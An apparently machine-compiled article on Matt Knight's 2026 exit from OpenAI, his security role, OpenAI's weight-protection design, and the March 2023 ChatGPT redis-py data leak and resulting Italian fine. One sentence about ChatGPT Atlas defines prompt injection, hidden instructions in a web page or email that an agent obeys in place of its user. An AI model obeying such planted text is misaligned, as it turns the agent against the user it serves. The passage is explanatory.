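# Matt Knight's departure from OpenAI in January 2026

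## What Knight announced and which post he held

Matt Knight ran security at OpenAI for most of his five and a half years there. He joined in June 2020 and announced on 26 January 2026 that he was leaving. He wrote on X, "I shared this note with @OpenAI today. Onward!", and attached a picture of the note.

*OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026), published by Storyboard18 the next day, is the fullest press account of the note. Knight recalled joining as the company's first security hire when it was preparing to launch GPT-3, an early language model, and an experimental interface that let outside programmers use it. He wrote that he and his colleagues had built a security programme that "now protects a global platform" with hundreds of millions of users, and that setting security standards for a new kind of technology was among the most meaningful parts of the job.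 In his last years there, he also led research and product development that resulted in the launch of Aardvark, OpenAI's AI agent for finding and fixing flaws in code.

Aardvark was also the reason Knight gave for the timing. AI CERTs' *Security Leadership Shift*, a blog post from a company that sells training certificates, quotes him as saying, "With Aardvark launched, this feels like the right moment to move on." The blog is a poor source, but the wording agrees with Storyboard18's paraphrase. Knight added that he expected the security organisation and the product to keep growing under new leadership. He thanked his colleagues, especially the security team, and said he looked forward to exploring new ideas, but he named no new employer.

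Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly, thanking Knight for building a world-class security team and for a foundational part in OpenAI's development, according to Storyboard18. In press reports, neither man mentioned a disagreement or an incident. That is weak evidence about Knight's motives, since people seldom air grievances in a farewell note to the whole company. The only stated reason for the departure is Knight's own, that a project was finished.

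By January 2026, Knight was no longer OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), and had probably left that post about half a year earlier. Most of the coverage still presented the news as the CISO's resignation, using his best-known title.

### What a CISO does, and how security differs from safety

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems, data and secrets. The CISO's staff decide who may log in to which systems, watch for intruders and respond when one gets in. Much of this work is tedious. In a December 2025 podcast interview, transcribed in StationLM's *The AI That Found A Bug In The World's Most Audited Code* (2025), Knight described one such chore, in which analysts read through records of the commands employees type on company machines, nearly all of them harmless, and judge whether any deserve a closer look.

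Knight's job at OpenAI was broader than his title suggests. *Matt Knight*, a speaker biography from the security training institute SANS, lists him as head of IT and privacy as well as security. Another, from the National Cryptologic Foundation, also lists research and a grant programme for outsiders working on cyber defence among his responsibilities.

Unlike most companies, an AI company also has to guard model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model on other computers without the company's permission and without any restrictions the company places on its own service.

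Safety is a separate function at OpenAI, which means preventing harm from what the models do or what people use them for. An intruder copying the weights would be a security failure, while a paying customer persuading the model to explain how to make a poison would be a safety failure. While Knight ran security, Lilian Weng led safety systems until she left in 2024, and Johannes Heidecke succeeded her. When Heidecke left, the company put safety under Mia Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*.

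OpenAI's work on securing its own systems is easy to confuse with its work on the cybersecurity risks of its models, partly because of the terms the company uses. In its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to grade dangerous capabilities, "cybersecurity" refers to a model's potential use in attacks on others, not to the protection of OpenAI's own computers. The company also put both subjects under one Safety and Security Committee, which it set up in May 2024 to advise the board. Knight sat on it as head of security beside Altman, Weng and other leaders of research and safety work, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts. The committee still existed in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the company's structure, described it as governing safety and security practices across OpenAI.

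Knight had a say in safety decisions for a time through the committee. But his own department was security, so his departure does not belong with the resignations of OpenAI's safety researchers.

### From head of security to vice president

Knight's title was head of security for his first four years. *Securing the Black Box* (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024), a May 2024 podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, lists him as "Head of Security" and the other two guests, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as chief information security officers (CISOs). He was evidently doing the same job under a plainer title. *Matthew Knight*, Black Hat's speaker page for its August 2024 hacking conference, still lists him as head of security.

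Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, resigned in September 2024, as did two senior research executives, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph. In a note to staff, Altman named Knight chief information security officer (CISO) and Mark Chen senior vice president of research, and said the three resignations were amicable and independent of each other, according to California Insider's *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer, 2 Other Executives Resign*.

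CIO News' *OpenAI promotes Matthew Knight to the position of CISO* quotes Altman's post as saying that Knight was getting the title "having already served in this capacity for a long time" and that the company had planned the change for a while. That would mean the promotion was not a hasty response to a leadership crisis. The podcast billing in May makes it easy to believe that Knight was already doing the job, but the claim that the change was planned rests on Altman's word.

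Knight was the sole CISO for only a few weeks. In October 2024 OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey from the data-analysis company Palantir, where he had worked for more than ten years, over six of them as CISO. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) reported that Stuckey would be co-CISO, sharing the role with Knight. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* instead described Stuckey as CISO, working alongside Knight, the "Head of Security". Knight later described his old position as "CISO and head of security", so he most likely held both titles and shared the first with Stuckey. No source explains how they divided the work.

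In 2025, Knight became vice president of security products and research. His job changed from defending OpenAI to building AI tools that other organisations could use to defend themselves, mainly Aardvark. "Prior to this, I was OpenAI's CISO and head of security", he told Joel de la Garza, the podcast's host, in December 2025. De la Garza congratulated him and said leaving the CISO job was "usually a reason to celebrate".

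### Who was CISO in January 2026

Seven weeks after that podcast appeared, news reports said Knight had resigned as CISO. Storyboard18 called him "vice president and chief information security officer", and Telecomlive's *OpenAI VP Matt Knight resigns* gave him the same title. A blog post by AI CERTs also treated the post of CISO as vacant, saying that OpenAI had named no successor and mentioning Stuckey as a possible caretaker.

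There is strong evidence that Knight was no longer CISO, contrary to the headlines. The best evidence comes from Knight himself, who spoke of the CISO job in the past tense on the podcast and gave his current title alongside it. The podcast's own page, AI + a16z's *The AI That Found A Bug In The World’s Most Audited Code*, also describes him as a former CISO who now leads Aardvark. Fordham University's *The Year of AI*, an independent announcement of a conference talk from earlier in 2025, describes what Knight did as CISO and head of security and adds that he "now serves as VP of security products".

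The Fordham page mistakenly lists the talk's moderator, Jason Healey, as "VP of Security Products, OpenAI". This looks like a copying error, because the page also gives that title to Knight in both the description of the talk and the list of speakers. Knight confirmed the title himself in December, so the error doesn't make the page less useful as evidence about him.

The reports about Stuckey fit too, although they need some care. In October 2025 OpenAI released a web browser with a built-in AI agent, and Stuckey responded for the company when critics asked about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that the agent obeys them instead of its user. The programmer Simon Willison identified him as OpenAI's CISO in the title of a 22 October post, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025). The Decoder,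 a German technology site, called him the company's head of security. On 23 December Fortune (2025) also called him CISO.

Two facts together settle the matter. Knight said he had given up the job, and Stuckey, the only other person who had held it, was still speaking for OpenAI as CISO a month before Knight left. The title "CISO" after Stuckey's name proves little by itself, because SecurityWeek had already used it for him without qualification in October 2024, when he was sharing the post. The Decoder's "head of security" is slightly stronger evidence, since that had been Knight's title for years, but journalists use the phrase loosely.

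Nobody has reported that Knight took the CISO post back between the podcast and his resignation, and Fortune's article, published in that period, still has Stuckey in the post. A simpler explanation is that reporters used Knight's most familiar title. Storyboard18 itself reported that he had lately been leading security products and research, which was his actual job.

No announcement on record gives the date of the handover, but it can be estimated. Knight said on the podcast that he had been in the role for five years. Counting from June 2020, that puts the handover at about June 2025, though he may have rounded by a few months. The Fordham announcement roughly supports this date. Its description of the talk lists o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, among the turning points for security teams, but does not mention GPT-5, which followed in August. The description was therefore probably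 written between those two releases, and Knight had already changed jobs by then. Stuckey most likely became sole CISO around the middle of 2025, and almost certainly before late October.

Knight was formally head of security for more than four of the five years that most accounts describe as his time as CISO. He held the CISO title for about nine months, nearly all of them jointly with Stuckey. The difference hardly matters for judging his work, since he ran the security programme throughout, but it matters a good deal for judging his exit. When Knight resigned, Stuckey had been at OpenAI for about fifteen months and had taken over responsibility for its defences some months earlier. The resignation therefore left the post in charge of security products and research vacant, but not the top post in the security department.

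### The "first security hire"

Knight claims to have been OpenAI's first security hire, but a Fortune headline of 18 March 2026 gave that distinction to Ari Herbert-Voss, co-founder of the start-up RunSybil. In the article, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*, Goldman (2026) writes that Herbert-Voss joined in 2019 as the "first security research hire". The headline left out "research", which explains most of the apparent conflict with Knight's claim.

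Herbert-Voss was a doctoral student at Harvard when OpenAI released GPT-2. He concluded that such models would change the economics of hacking, and sent a couple of demonstrations to Altman and to Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy. Both were worried about misuse of language models and asked him to come and study it. He studied what attackers might do with the technology, which under the definitions above is closer to safety than to security. Goldman's account does not suggest that he was in charge of protecting OpenAI's own network, the job Knight came to do a year later.

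Brad Lightcap, who joined OpenAI in 2018 and was its chief financial officer until 2022, may have set up some of its security before Knight arrived. When Lightcap announced his own departure in August 2026, he said he had created the "first versions" of several departments. Fortune (2026) lists corporate security among them, along with finance, legal and HR. Lightcap gave no dates, but if he meant the years before Knight arrived in June 2020, some security arrangements were already in place, and the common story that Knight built the programme from nothing needs a small correction. But an executive who looks after security along with half a dozen other departments is not a security hire in the ordinary sense.

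Knight's version therefore holds up if it means that he was the first person OpenAI employed specifically to protect the company. The claim comes from Knight himself, and the press repeated it without checking, but neither of the other two accounts contradicts it.

### Before and after OpenAI

Knight has a bachelor's degree in engineering from Dartmouth College. Before OpenAI he co-founded Agitator, a radio specialist that SANS describes as a cybersecurity research and development start-up. CIO News reports that Agitator built systems for managing the radio spectrum dynamically, in which transmitters change frequencies as conditions change. Traditionally, each user has a fixed band. Such systems raise security concerns because a hostile transmitter can jam or deceive the others.

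CIO News also reports that Knight spent more than six and a half years at Agitator, which would put his start there around the end of 2013. That figure may be unreliable, because the same article opens by announcing that Knight "will be joining" OpenAI and a few lines later says he has been there for almost four years.

As of early December 2026, more than ten months after the note, no new employer, company or post for Knight is on the public record.

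## The security programme he built from 2020

An AI company's most valuable property is its model weights, which it cannot simply lock away because they are useful only while a computer is running them. ChatGPT's servers need the weights to answer users, and researchers need them to develop new models, so an intruder can look for them on those servers or on the researchers' systems. Owners of other digital secrets can often keep them offline, and OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) gives the examples of the master keys behind secure websites and cryptocurrency in a "cold wallet" with no internet connection.

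Knight's department also had to protect OpenAI's training methods, whatever users had typed into ChatGPT, and the public programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the models. Employees know the training methods, and a rival who learned them could build a similar model without copying any weights. The API has to accept requests from strangers, so a competitor can sign up as an ordinary customer, collect a large number of answers and train its own model on them, which researchers call distillation. Better protection for the weights would not prevent this. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing it, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

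The likely attackers include criminals, who want data they can sell, and governments, which want the technology. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims" were pursuing AI, which presumably means states. Insiders are another threat, and some of them do not work for OpenAI, because its research runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI wanted protection against rogue cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, and anyone who corrupted them or stole their logins. In a May 2025 document for governments, OpenAI also listed threats to its supply chain, where an attacker might tamper with equipment or software before it arrives.

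OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) mentions a recent spear-phishing campaign (deceptive messages tailored to particular people) against the company's employees. In a 2024 study for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues concluded that protecting model weights adequately would take much greater investment.

### From an experiment to 400 million weekly users

Most of these problems were smaller when Knight arrived, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. A break-in then would mainly have exposed the company's research. By March 2025 OpenAI had more than 400 million weekly users, including businesses and governments, and a break-in could expose their secrets too. The security team had also become involved in training models. In the interview that StationLM transcribed, Knight recalled the GPT-4 training effort of summer 2022 as "all hands on deck" for security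 staff as well as researchers.

Knight ran security, privacy and IT together. He said on *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), a podcast from OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, that he had been building all three since 2020. IT departments typically hand out laptops and accounts, so a security chief who also runs IT can tighten a login rule without first persuading another executive. However, he also has to judge the security of systems he runs himself.

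Knight may have had Brad Lightcap's first version of corporate security to build on. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) reports Lightcap's remark about it, but the remark does not describe what that version contained.

### How the 2024 design guards model weights

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is the most detailed public account of the programme. It lists Knight as one of nine contributors and covers the supercomputers on which OpenAI trains its models, where unreleased weights are what an attacker would most want to steal.

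The thief first has to log in through Microsoft's Entra ID, which OpenAI uses to check identities. Entra ID assesses the risk of each new session and detects unusual logins, so a correct password entered on an unfamiliar computer might trigger a further check.

If the login works, the thief gets only the researcher's own permissions, and OpenAI tries to give each person and program the least access that the work requires. If the researcher can't open the storage that holds sensitive weights, the thief would have to request access through AccessManager, a service OpenAI built for granting permissions, and more than one person would have to approve. Approvals also expire, so a thief using the account of a researcher who already had access to weights would lose it at that point unless the approvers renewed it.

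The thief might instead look for the passwords and keys that programs use to identify themselves to one another. Engineers sometimes leave these in ordinary files. OpenAI keeps them in key management services, which release them only to authorised programs and users, so breaking into one program should not give the thief the keys to all the others. For some riskier tasks, OpenAI adds gVisor, software that separates a program from the rest of the machine it runs on and makes it harder for hostile code to spread.

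A thief who can read the weights still has to get them out. The storage connects privately to OpenAI's environment, which limits its exposure to the internet. Traffic from inside that environment can go only to destinations on an approved list. A thief could try to add a destination, but changes to the infrastructure's code also need approval from several people. An automated system enforces the approved settings, usually several times a day, so an opening made by hand should not last long. OpenAI also has ways of detecting intruders, which it keeps secret.

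An outsider with a single stolen password would struggle to get past these controls, but insiders are harder to stop. A researcher who already has access to weights needs no new approval until that access expires, and dishonest approvers could let an accomplice in. A thief who controls an account at one of the approved destinations could also send the weights there. OpenAI allowed exceptions, with compensating safeguards, because researchers need to change their systems quickly. Its summary of the protections for weights begins "These measures may include", which does not guarantee that all of them were in place everywhere. Some staff criticised the company's control of internal access. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) later listed insider-risk programmes among the company's defences.

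A computer also has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, so an attacker who takes over that computer may be able to copy them. In its May 2024 post, OpenAI proposed giving each AI chip a cryptographic identity and keeping the weights encrypted until they reached a chip with permission to unlock them. OpenAI called this technology "nascent" and did not expect it to be flawless. It also wanted to explore remote "kill switches" that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data after a break-in. These were research goals rather than defences that Knight had built.

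OpenAI tightened its internal rules further over the next year. SiliconANGLE (2025) and City AM, both retelling a Financial Times report, described fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, systems with no connection to outside networks, and projects so compartmentalised that colleagues could not discuss them with one another. The reports appeared in July 2025, when Stuckey had probably taken over as sole CISO, but at least some of the measures date from Knight's time. OpenAI had already compartmentalised work on o1, a model it developed in 2024. SiliconANGLE also listed a ban on unapproved outgoing traffic among the new measures, but that ban was already in the June 2024 design.

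### Bounties and grants for outsiders

OpenAI launched its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, with the company Bugcrowd managing submissions and payments (OpenAI, 2023). Rewards ran from $200 for a minor flaw to $20,000 for an exceptional one. OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025.

OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions through the scheme by the time of that increase, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. That is about nine a month, which shows that outsiders were using the scheme and that OpenAI was paying them. The count is a poor measure of how secure the systems were, because it depends on how many people are looking as well as on how many flaws there are. Bounty hunters also work mostly on what they can reach from the internet, and OpenAI designed its research environment to be hard to reach.

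The cybersecurity grant programme, which also began in 2023, supported people using AI to defend computer systems in general. OpenAI set aside $1 million for it, in increments of $10,000. Recipients could get money or credit for using OpenAI's models, and the company refused to fund projects for attacking systems. Its list of suggested topics included finding security flaws in source code and patching them automatically, which Aardvark would do two years later. The list also included the chip-level protection that OpenAI wanted for its own model weights.

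By March 2025 OpenAI had reviewed more than a thousand grant applications and funded 28 projects. It said it had gained insights into prompt injection and secure code generation, among other subjects, but published no overall assessment of what the grants achieved.

OpenAI also hosted about 100 people from universities and industry for a day of talks during the week of the 2025 RSA security conference, and Altman answered questions for about an hour, according to an attendee's newsletter, Executive Offense's *RSA Week WrapUp, Sitting Down with Sam Altman* (2025).

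### Language models in the security team

Knight came to OpenAI hoping to build a security programme around AI, but found that GPT-3 could automate none of it. The model could sometimes get by on trivia or multiple-choice questions, but when his team gave it security log lines to classify or code with a bug to find, it failed or gave a made-up answer. It could process only a little text at once, and it split text into units that were poorly suited to technical records.

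His opinion changed in the summer of 2022, when the team got access to a version of GPT-4 about halfway through its training. They told it to act as an expert analyst, gave it records of commands typed on company machines, and asked whether a human should investigate. It did not flag someone setting up a web server, and added tips for making the server safer. When the team made the examples more suspicious, with commands that touched stored secrets or opened a reverse shell (a connection that lets an attacker control a machine from outside), GPT-4 flagged them.

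For another test they used more than 60,000 internal messages from a criminal gang, which had appeared online after the gang broke up. The messages were in Russian, with a lot of slang and shorthand. GPT-4 answered questions about whom the gang was attacking and how, and identified transport companies among the targets. It also found signs that the gang was breaking in through a security appliance, and that many victims were managing to remove the gang from their systems. Knight thought the same work would otherwise have needed a team of linguists and technical experts.

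These were informal trials, and Knight gave no error rates. A log reviewer's most serious error is missing a real intrusion, and a few staged examples cannot show how often GPT-4 would do that. Knight also told the story in December 2025, while promoting a security product. His account is good evidence of why his team started using GPT-4, but much weaker evidence of how well it reviewed logs.

At the RSA conference in May 2024, Knight described four everyday ways his team used AI, according to Pluralsight's *How OpenAI is using their own AI in house for cybersecurity* (2024). GPT-4 sent employees' questions to the right security engineer, and a language model turned engineers' chats into first drafts of incident reports. When an employee chose an unsafe setting, a chatbot asked whether they had meant to, so the engineer who took up the case already had the answer. Models also sorted bug bounty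 submissions, many of which were spam.

Mistakes in most of these jobs do little harm. If the model misdirects a question, an engineer still reads it, and engineers can correct a bad draft. Sorting bounty submissions is riskier, because a model that wrongly marks a real flaw as out of scope could delay its repair. Engineers reviewed the submissions after the models had sorted them, but it is unclear from Pluralsight's account whether they also reviewed the ones the models had rejected.

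Knight warned that language models invent CVE identifiers, the public catalogue numbers for known flaws, and that they handle recordings of network traffic poorly. In the OpenSSF interview, published in June 2024, he said the models had historically underperformed at finding and fixing flaws in source code. By the end of 2025, he was leading a product that found and fixed such flaws.

### The Safety and Security Committee

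OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training its next frontier model. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led it. The other members were Knight and his colleagues Aleksander Madry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman and Jakub Pachocki. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June when he became a director.

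Knight probably sat on the committee for less than four months. On 16 September OpenAI turned it into an independent body of the board, and *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) lists only four members: D'Angelo, Seligman, Nakasone and a new chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Altman was no longer a member, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, and Taylor was no longer listed either. The security and safety teams would now have "regular engagement" with the committee, which suggests that Knight stopped being a member and briefed the committee instead.

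The change also gave the committee power to delay a model's release. Knight had been a member when its stated job was to make recommendations. Those recommendations included more staff for the security team's round-the-clock operations and stricter separation of information inside the company, both of which fell within his department.

Two of the original members left OpenAI in 2024. Schulman went to its rival Anthropic in August, and Weng left in November. Madry stayed, but in July 2024 he lost his post as head of preparedness, the team that studied catastrophic risks. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that of the committee's original staff members, only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar jobs.

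### What outsiders have checked

Nearly everything on record about how the programme worked comes from OpenAI and Knight. Independent auditors have examined part of it, mainly the part serving business customers. For their main report, a SOC 2 Type 2, auditors test whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, one report covers January to June 2025, probably Knight's last months as CISO. Only customers with accounts can read it. OpenAI also has a public certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, which covers the API and the versions of ChatGPT for large companies and universities.

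OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes the company's business products as "evaluated by" a registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, but the accompanying badge is for Level One, which is a self-assessment.

In July 2025, experts from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to look for vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI reported that they found some. A search for flaws by skilled outsiders is a harder test than a review of procedures, but this one covered a single product.

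Protection of the weights has had much less outside scrutiny that the public can inspect. OpenAI said in June 2024 that a leading security consultancy had tried to break into the research environment, but it did not name the firm or publish the results. In March 2025 it said another firm, SpecterOps, was continuously simulating attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, but again it published no results. In 2024 OpenAI was also looking for a suitable standard for auditing the research environment. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a list of what its auditors cover, updated in July 2026, includes only products.

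## The ChatGPT data leak of March 2023

The first large public security failure of Knight's tenure was a data leak from ChatGPT on Monday 20 March 2023. According to the Security Affairs news report *OpenAI* (Paganini, 2023), users began complaining that day that other people's conversation histories were appearing in their accounts. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, later restored it, and then restored the history feature, except for a few hours of history.

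OpenAI published its technical explanation, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, on Friday 24 March. A fault in free software that its servers relied on, not a break-in, had sent some users' data to others. The fault had suddenly become common because of a change OpenAI made to those servers.

### How one user's data reached another

OpenAI kept copies of user information in a cache, a fast data store, so that ChatGPT would not be slowed by searching the main database for every request. The cache ran on Redis, and ChatGPT's servers communicated with it through redis-py, an open-source library (code that anyone may use and inspect).

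Opening a new connection to the cache for every query also takes time, so redis-py keeps a shared pool of open connections. A server takes a connection from the pool, sends a query, reads the reply and returns the connection for the next request, which may be for a different user. Replies arrive in the order the queries were sent, with no label showing whose they are, so the server reads the next one. This works as long as the server has read every reply before it returns the connection to the pool.

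Suppose Maria opens ChatGPT and the server requests her chat titles from the cache. She then closes the page, and the server cancels the request. This is harmless unless the cancellation comes after the request is sent but before the reply is received. In that case, the cache still replies, but the reply goes unread. The library put the connection back in the pool anyway, with Maria's titles still in it.

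Then Tom opens ChatGPT, and the server happens to use the same connection. It requests Tom's titles but reads the first reply waiting there, which contains Maria's titles, and shows him those. Tom's own titles arrive just after and stay in the connection for whoever uses it next.

drago-balto (2023), in *Off by 1*, a public bug report, reproduced the fault with a short script. The script stored the word "foo" under one name and "bar" under another, asked for "foo", cancelled the request a thousandth of a second later and then asked for "bar". It got "foo". The replies after that were one behind as well.

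Most of the time, the mix-up on OpenAI's servers only caused an error. If the leftover reply was the wrong type of data for the new request, the request failed and the user had to try again. When the type happened to match, the server did not detect the mix-up and sent the data to the wrong person.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change to its server that inadvertently caused a spike in cancelled requests. The company did not say what the change was. From then on, every connection had a small chance of returning someone else's data.

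### What leaked, and how many people it affected

Some users saw titles from another active user's chat history. OpenAI said the first message of a newly created conversation might also have been visible if both people were using ChatGPT around the same time.

When it investigated further, the company found that between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time the fault had also exposed payment details of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. Some subscription confirmation emails went to the wrong people and showed the type and last four digits of another user's card. A subscriber who opened the "Manage my subscription" page might also have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and card type, last four digits and expiry date. The fault never exposed full card numbers.

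OpenAI estimated that payment details may have been visible for 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during those nine hours. This is an upper limit, because another person could see the details only by opening a misdirected email or visiting the subscription page. OpenAI believed the number of people whose data was actually revealed was "extremely low". The company was in the best position to know, but nobody outside it has confirmed the estimate.

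The 1.2% covers only payment details. OpenAI gave no figure for leaked chat titles, and its public account gave no total number of people affected. A chat title that named an illness or a legal problem could be more embarrassing than the last four digits of a card. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority (the Garante), gives one national figure. OpenAI told the authority that it had emailed 440 people in Italy who might have been affected.

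OpenAI said some data may also have leaked before 20 March, although it had not confirmed any case. This is plausible because the library already had the flaw, and the server change only made it cause errors more often.

### The repair

OpenAI sent the maintainers of Redis a patch as soon as it had identified the bug. It added checks to its own code to ensure that data returned by the cache belonged to the user who requested it. It searched its logs to make sure that messages were available only to the right users, and combined several sources of data to work out whom to notify. It also improved its logging to spot the fault if it recurred, and strengthened the cache to make connection errors less likely under heavy load. The company told affected users that their payment information might have been exposed, and apologised.

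The first patch to the library was incomplete. On 24 March, someone asked under drago-balto's bug report whether this was the OpenAI problem. "Yep, that's the one", drago-balto answered, adding that the fix had not fully solved it. In a follow-up report, *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open, in unsafe state*, drago-balto explained that the patch protected only pipelines, which send several commands together. Single commands could still go wrong in version 4.5.3, which was meant to fix the bug.

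The flaw has two CVE identifiers because the first patch fixed only part of it. NVD's *CVE-2023-28858*, an entry added to the US government's vulnerability database in response to the ChatGPT reports, covers that part. Tenable's *CVE-2023-28859* covers the rest, which the maintainers fixed in versions 4.4.4 and 4.5.4.

OpenAI had said on 24 March that the bug "only appeared" in the part of redis-py that handles clusters of Redis servers, and that it "has now been fixed". Neither statement was quite right, since drago-balto's script produced the same fault without a cluster and still did after the first patch. The remaining fault mattered mostly to other companies using the library. ChatGPT's users were probably safe by then, because OpenAI had added a check that should catch a reply meant for someone else even if the library returns the wrong one.

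OpenAI also told the Garante in May 2023 that the bug had been previously unknown. The company may not have known about it, but drago-balto had reported it publicly on 17 March, three days before the leak, and suggested closing a connection after a cancelled request instead of reusing it. It is not publicly known whether drago-balto worked for OpenAI. merunes-goldman (2023), in *[Bug] Aioredis cancellation of blocking operations stucks next operations* had reported a related fault on 7 February.

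It would be harsh to blame OpenAI's security staff for missing two bug reports about one of the many libraries a large website uses. Even after the leak, *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed the flaw as "low" severity (3.7 out of 10). The score describes the library in general and cannot reflect what a particular company keeps in its cache.

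### How far OpenAI was to blame

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the leak under the heading *ChatGPT bug leaked users' conversation histories*. One saw it as evidence that OpenAI lacked a "security mindset", and feared that the company was as careless in developing AI as it was with user data. Another disagreed completely, arguing that the bug was in a respected and actively maintained project, so any company with a public website was about equally likely to be affected. This commenter added that no company can prove all its third-party code correct before launching.

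The reply was that a company can protect itself against a flaw in third-party code without having found it first. It could check that each response from the cache belongs to the right user, wait for new versions of a library to stabilize before installing them, and test its systems under heavy load before releasing a change.

The first of these precautions would have stopped the leak. OpenAI added such a check within four days, so it can't have been too difficult. Delaying new versions would have done little, because INCIBE lists the flaw in every version from 4.2.0 onwards and it had survived several releases. Load testing might have helped, because most of the corrupted replies caused errors. A realistic test of the server change could have shown a jump in failed requests before any customer was affected.

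OpenAI made the change that triggered the bug and had no second check to contain it, though the second commenter is right that the bug itself is weak evidence about the company. The exposure lasted nine hours. OpenAI did not say when its staff first noticed, but a burst of errors starting at 1 a.m. was a warning they might have caught sooner. The later improvements to logging suggest that the fault had been hard to see.

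It is less clear how much of this counts against Knight. His department's main job was to keep intruders out, and the leak is not evidence of how well it did that. Product engineers outside his department probably wrote and released the server code. Still, Knight was responsible for privacy as well as security, and a security team would normally ask engineers to check that one customer cannot see another's data. The fairest criticism is that in early 2023 the programme had not yet caught up with ChatGPT, which was less than four months old.

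OpenAI handled the disclosure better. Its own investigation found that payment details had been exposed, and within four days it reported this publicly and explained the fault in enough detail for other programmers to follow. It had little choice about admitting the leak of chat titles, since users had already seen them. It did not publicly disclose an intrusion from earlier that year.

### The Italian fine and its annulment

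The leak also led to a three-year legal dispute in Italy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, a company normally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the responsible authority. OpenAI reported this one to the Irish regulator on 23 March, a day before it incorporated its Irish subsidiary. It never notified the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, which opened an inquiry after learning of the leak from the press.

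OpenAI argued that it had given the Irish regulator a breakdown by country, including Italy, and had assumed in good faith that the regulator would share it. The Garante answered that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time of the leak, so the Irish regulator had no special authority over it, and the Garante was responsible for people in Italy.

On 30 March 2023 the Garante issued an emergency order stopping OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended access there. The leak had prompted the inquiry, but the order objected more broadly to the use of personal data to train models without a legal basis, the poor information given to the people concerned, inaccurate answers about them and the lack of any age check. After OpenAI offered to take concrete measures, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) suspended the ban, subject to nine conditions.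 These covered matters such as privacy notices, objections to training and age checks, but none required OpenAI to improve the security of its systems.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. When the authority announced the fine that December, ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported mainly on the findings about training data and transparency. The only charge arising from the leak was that OpenAI had failed to notify the Garante. The authority did not charge the company with inadequate security, so the fine would have been weak evidence against Knight's defences even if it had stood.

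A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). On 18 March 2026 the same court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. A company with a single base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has that base for data processing that affects several countries. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, and the court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish regulator.

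The Garante had argued that this rule did not apply to infringements that were already complete, such as a missed deadline for reporting a breach. The court found no legal basis for the distinction. It did not decide whether OpenAI should have notified the Garante in March 2023.

Possibly no regulator can now rule on that question. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a summary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, presumes that the Irish regulator will deal with the alleged infringements. The law professor Theodore Christakis and the data protection lawyer Giulio Monga doubt this, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The deadline for reporting the leak passed before OpenAI's Irish subsidiary existed, and the court did not say that Ireland had gained authority over earlier conduct. *Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis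 and Monga, 2026) calls the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive.

The Garante has "temporarily removed" its decision from its website. It could still appeal to Italy's highest court in June 2026, but there appears to be no report that it has.

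## The 2023 intrusion and staff warnings about internal security

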